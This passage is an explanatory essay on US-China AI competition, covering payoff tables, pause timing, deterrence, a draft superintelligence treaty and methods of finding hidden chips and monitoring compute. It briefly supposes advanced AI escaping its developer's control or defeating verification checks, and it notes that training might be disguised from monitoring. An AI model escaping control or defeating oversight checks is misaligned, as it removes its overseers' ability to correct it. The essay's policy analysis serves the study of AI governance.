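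The model has no governments or treaties, no small accidents from which anyone could learn, and only one finish line. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts that real AI development has a finish line or a clear winner. The model's result about information concerns rivals' capability. Inspections that showed how close a rival was to finishing might make a race more dangerous, but both sides could find it easier to slow down if inspections confirmed the rival's precautions.

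### Two games with different remedies

Game theorists use small tables to show why two countries might fail to cooperate even when both would benefit. In the examples below, each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
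| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States does better by racing, whatever China does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. A promise alone doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking it.

The remedy is to make the expected penalty for cheating larger than the gain. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q*, and the cheat then loses *F*. Breaking the agreement then brings 4 − *qF* on average, so keeping it is better when *qF* is more than 1. With a penalty of 2, the inspectors would have to catch more than half of all cheating.

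| Stag hunt | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, but may each leave to chase a hare. Neither country wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping, because keeping it is worth 4 and breaking it is worth 3. Each will still race if it expects the other to. If *p* is the chance that China holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) to the United States and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is more than one half. Reassurance matters more than punishment here, so inspections that let a country prove it is holding back, along with contact between experts, could be enough to sustain an agreement.

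The right game model depends partly on what people believe about AI. Someone who expects very advanced AI to give its first owner lasting military dominance will see a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who expects it to escape its developer's control will see a stag hunt, because winning the race would be worthless. The two governments may also face different games on different issues. Warning each other about accidents looks like a stag hunt, while limiting military AI is probably closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

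### How long a pause without China would last

Suppose the United States and its allies stop advancing their most capable models and China does not. If China starts *g* months behind and advances at a fraction *r* of the frontier's previous pace, it catches up after about *g*/*r* months. With a gap of 6 months, that takes 6 months at the full previous pace (*r* = 1) and 12 months at half that pace (*r* = 0.5). With a gap of 4 to 9 months and the same two speeds, the catch-up time ranges from 4 to 18 months.

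*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also estimates that an American pause might gain about six months. It adds that a pause by the United States and China, without worldwide enforcement, would probably last only a couple of years before the next country caught up. The reasoning for including China therefore also supports eventually including other countries.

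The calculation treats *r* as fixed, but a pause would change it. Chinese developers might slow down once there was nobody ahead to learn from. Or engineers and investors could move to China, or AI could speed up Chinese research until *r* was above 1. A theft of American model weights could reduce *g* to almost nothing overnight. The gap between unreleased models may also be larger or smaller than the gap between released ones.

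The calculation also leaves out how useful the months would be. Six months might be enough to fix a known weakness or negotiate with Beijing, but far too little to learn how to control systems more capable than people. When China catches up, the United States loses its lead, but neither country has necessarily built anything catastrophic.

### A coalition of democracies first

In an October 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an "entente" of democracies. They would secure their chip supply, develop AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking machines from their rivals. Once clearly ahead, they would share AI's benefits with countries that supported them, until even their adversaries were better off accepting the same terms. One account of the proposal is titled *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*.

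A supporter of the entente can accept the race model and still reach this conclusion, because a leader far ahead can take precautions that a leader in a close race cannot. There is also a political argument that it matters who develops powerful AI first, because a government that answers to voters and courts may be less likely to use it against its own citizens. Anthropic has since argued that democracies already have a substantial lead in compute and should mainly avoid squandering it. In US Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

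A lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to work on safety. American companies also race each other, and one that slowed down might lose to a competitor in California long before a Chinese company caught up. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's politics. If nobody can control a superintelligence, a democracy gains nothing by building one. *Current Affairs*, an American left-wing magazine, objects to dividing the world simply into good democracies and bad autocracies, and does not trust the American government with such power.

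Staying ahead of China can be compatible with slowing down, because a larger lead would make it easier for the United States to pace its AI development. In September 2026, the German Marshall Fund reported, Amodei called for pacing frontier development so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Trump rejected the idea, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Even with a larger lead, American companies and officials would still have to choose to slow down.

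### Deterrence instead of a treaty

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a different approach called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war it could not survive. According to TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, under MAIM the United States would warn rivals that any destabilising AI project, especially one aiming for superintelligence, would provoke retaliation. It would also expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks, watch foreign AI programmes more closely, tighten chip controls and strengthen its own industry.

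Deterrence is attractive because it doesn't require trust or for China to sign an agreement. It relies on each government protecting itself, which governments do more reliably than they keep promises. China would hold back because it expected American sabotage, and the United States would have to expect the same from China.

But the two governments might disagree about when an ordinary training run had become a bid for superintelligence. An attack on a data centre could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent. Deterrence also depends on finding secret projects, which is the hardest practical problem for a treaty, and it would have to do so without inspectors' access. To make deterrence safer, the two governments would have to tell each other which projects they considered intolerable, which is itself a form of coordination that includes China.

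### Would China cheat?

Sceptics can point to China's illegal CFC production and disputed missile exports. They can also argue that China would be less likely than the United States to be caught cheating, because its government can silence whistleblowers and reporters, while secrets often leak from American companies. An agreement might then restrain only the United States. The temptation to cheat would also be stronger than it was with CFCs, since a secret lead in AI could be worth a great deal.

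This is a good reason to reject an agreement that relies on trust. Scher and colleagues start from the same suspicion and expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips. The risk from cheating depends on how much a country could do before anyone noticed, and whether the others could respond in time. A small secret project might break the rules without threatening anyone. A fair comparison also has to include what happens without an agreement, when China can do the same work openly.

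### Is China racing?

Much of the case against restraint assumes that China is trying to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or outperform people at most cognitive tasks. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke dispute this in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article for The Wire China. They found that most of China's influential policy advisers were not convinced AGI was imminent, and that its top leaders had not made AGI a national priority. Official plans focused on using AI throughout the economy. They also saw no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

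Beijing's conduct since then partly supports them. If officials had believed that AGI was two years away and would decide who dominated the world, they would have been unlikely to restrict imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to help Chinese chipmakers. Chinese companies' much lower spending is weaker evidence, because it may reflect a shortage of money and chips.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. The five-year plan of March 2026 includes a brief commitment to explore paths towards general AI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said that AGI is his company's goal. Officials may also have changed their minds after seeing what American models could do in 2026, and a secret project would leave little public trace. Most likely, several Chinese companies are racing towards AGI, but their government so far mostly is not.

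Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research co-written with Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes how American technology companies promoted the idea of a race in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. This served their interests, because fear of China is a useful argument against regulation. But the fear has some basis, since Chinese companies are close behind.

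Even if China is not racing, a Chinese company that only wants to sell better software could undo an American pause by overtaking the developers that paused. The Chinese government's aims matter more for whether an agreement is possible. Leaders who want economic growth from AI could accept a limit on the most dangerous systems more easily than leaders who want to build those systems first, as long as ordinary uses could continue.

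### Where rivals could work together

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in 44 government and company documents, 30 of them Chinese. They read each in its original language, coded 430 passages by subject, and judged how far the two countries agreed.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
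|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting many groups |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias | Testing models; outside audits; licensing; watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; liability; disclosure of information |

The agreement is strongest on the least contentious subjects and weaker on dangerous capabilities. One 2024 draft of a Chinese standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference. CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, tested models on hazardous chemicals but classed the subject as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. American documents focused more on whether a model made chemical or biological weapons easier to build. Some of the overlap may have disappeared since the analysis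 was finished in June 2024, because many of the American passages came from a Biden executive order that Trump has since revoked.

Working together on a shared concern can also be risky. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four dangers. Joint research could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to plant a hidden flaw. They judge that researching verification and writing shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, are less risky than building shared infrastructure or testing models together. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent wanted from the official dialogue is thus one of the harder kinds of cooperation to do safely, particularly when it involves biological and nuclear knowledge.

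The United States has shared safety technology with an enemy before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

Narrow cooperation like this could produce tools and working relationships that a stricter agreement would need, without either government having to slow down first. It would not limit how capable AI becomes.

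### A draft treaty that needs both countries

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would go much further. They work for MIRI, which thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft has the United States and China lead a coalition as the first members of its executive council, and bans the development of superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

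The main rules would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. By the paper's estimate, DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24, so no company could legally train a similar model again. People could keep using existing models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility.

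The draft also bans some AI research, because better methods would undermine the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 operations, which would need no approval, could match what takes 10^24 today. Inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary computers. Researchers have therefore started to study how to police research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) lists 28 possible methods, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, but says that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable.

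Scher and colleagues admit that under the treaty America would give up its lead, useful AI would be delayed, and governments would gain powers they could abuse. Tracking researchers would be a particular worry in China, where the state already supervises scientists closely. They accept these drawbacks because they think humanity could otherwise go extinct. Someone who puts that risk at one in a thousand, or who expects companies to solve the control problem in time, could reasonably reject the treaty.

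The terms have some appeal for China. Its leaders have always rejected limits that would keep them behind, but this draft sets the same limit for everyone and gives China a privileged position, as the nuclear treaty did. The United States would give up more than China. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government has the political will, and propose starting with smaller steps that build confidence.

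### Finding hidden chips

Verifying such a treaty means checking what known data centres do and making sure there are no secret ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats secret data centres as the harder problem.

New chips are the easiest to track, because production depends on a few companies, including TSMC, ASML and three makers of high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre that uses it. China's own chips are a growing exception, because American export controls have pushed China towards a separate supply chain. Foreigners could count those chips only with China's permission.

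Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings that house only about 15%. Chinese owners hold 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million. With more work, researchers could probably trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

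Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s uses about ten megawatts and needs cooling towers that look unusual for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 H100s needs only the kind of cooler that many hospitals and hotels have, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above ten megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

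Whether these limits matter depends on the treaty. The table shows roughly how long a secret site would take to reach three training limits that researchers have proposed. It assumes that an H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second and that the site gets 40% of that speed in practice.

| Size of secret site | Chance of finding it | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
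| 100,000 H100s | High, even if someone tries to hide it | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 H100s | Good, unless someone hides it | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Poor | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 100 H100s | Very poor | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |

A limit of 10^27 FLOP is fairly easy to enforce, because only a huge site could break it within a few years. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would restrict AI development much more, but a site too small for satellites to recognise could break it in a month. This is why the draft treaty's rule on groups of 16 chips makes sense, since 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. To enforce that rule, inspectors would have to find very small groups of chips, which they cannot yet do without informants or good records.

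The ten-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten did not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what would happen after someone found a violation.

### Inspecting data centres and monitoring their use

Inspectors can already visit a known data centre and count its chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive, and video inspection as relatively established. China and the United States would each be reluctant to let the other's officials into their best data centres. On-site visits are also labour-intensive and cannot show what the chips were doing the week before.

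Chips could also report their location. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers this possible soon and cites an estimate of less than $1 million to set up and run the system for several years. Politics may be the larger obstacle, since Chinese regulators have already summoned Nvidia over proposals for tracking features in its chips.

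Monitoring what chips do is much less developed. Software can recognise AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy in one study, but researchers have not properly tested it against someone trying to disguise the training. Under another method, developers would have to save copies of a model at intervals during training, along with a record of the data. Inspectors would repeat a short stretch of the training and check that it produced the next copy. This could expose a false report, but nobody has yet made it secure and efficient enough for a treaty.

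Reliable meters built into chips would take the longest. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and four more years before enough chips had them, which would mean 2032 at the earliest if work started now. Ansari judges that the methods a treaty most needs are the least mature, and they have to be ready before chip production spreads to more countries.

Devices outside the chips might be ready sooner, because data centres could add some of them to equipment they already own. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway, so far only a schematic design, that would record the data moving in and out of a group of chips in a way both sides could trust. Baker and colleagues expect both these devices and on-chip ones to be open to circumvention until engineers have done substantially more work.

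Methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary spying, need little new technology. Baker and colleagues think these methods could give some assurance with relatively little preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret military project would take a far greater risk than an American who reported a breach by a private company, though neither would be safe. More capable AI could make all these methods harder to use, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that such systems could not defeat.

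Governments could start by testing these methods on exported chips, because the United States already wants to know who is using them. Baker and colleagues suggest that good monitoring could eventually replace some blanket export bans, which would give China something in return for accepting it. To interest China, the United States would have to offer that exchange openly and put its own data centres under similar checks.

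Some rules do not need new devices. If both countries adopted the same biological tests, each could use its existing staff and computers to check the other's results by repeating the tests on released models, including Chinese open-weight ones.
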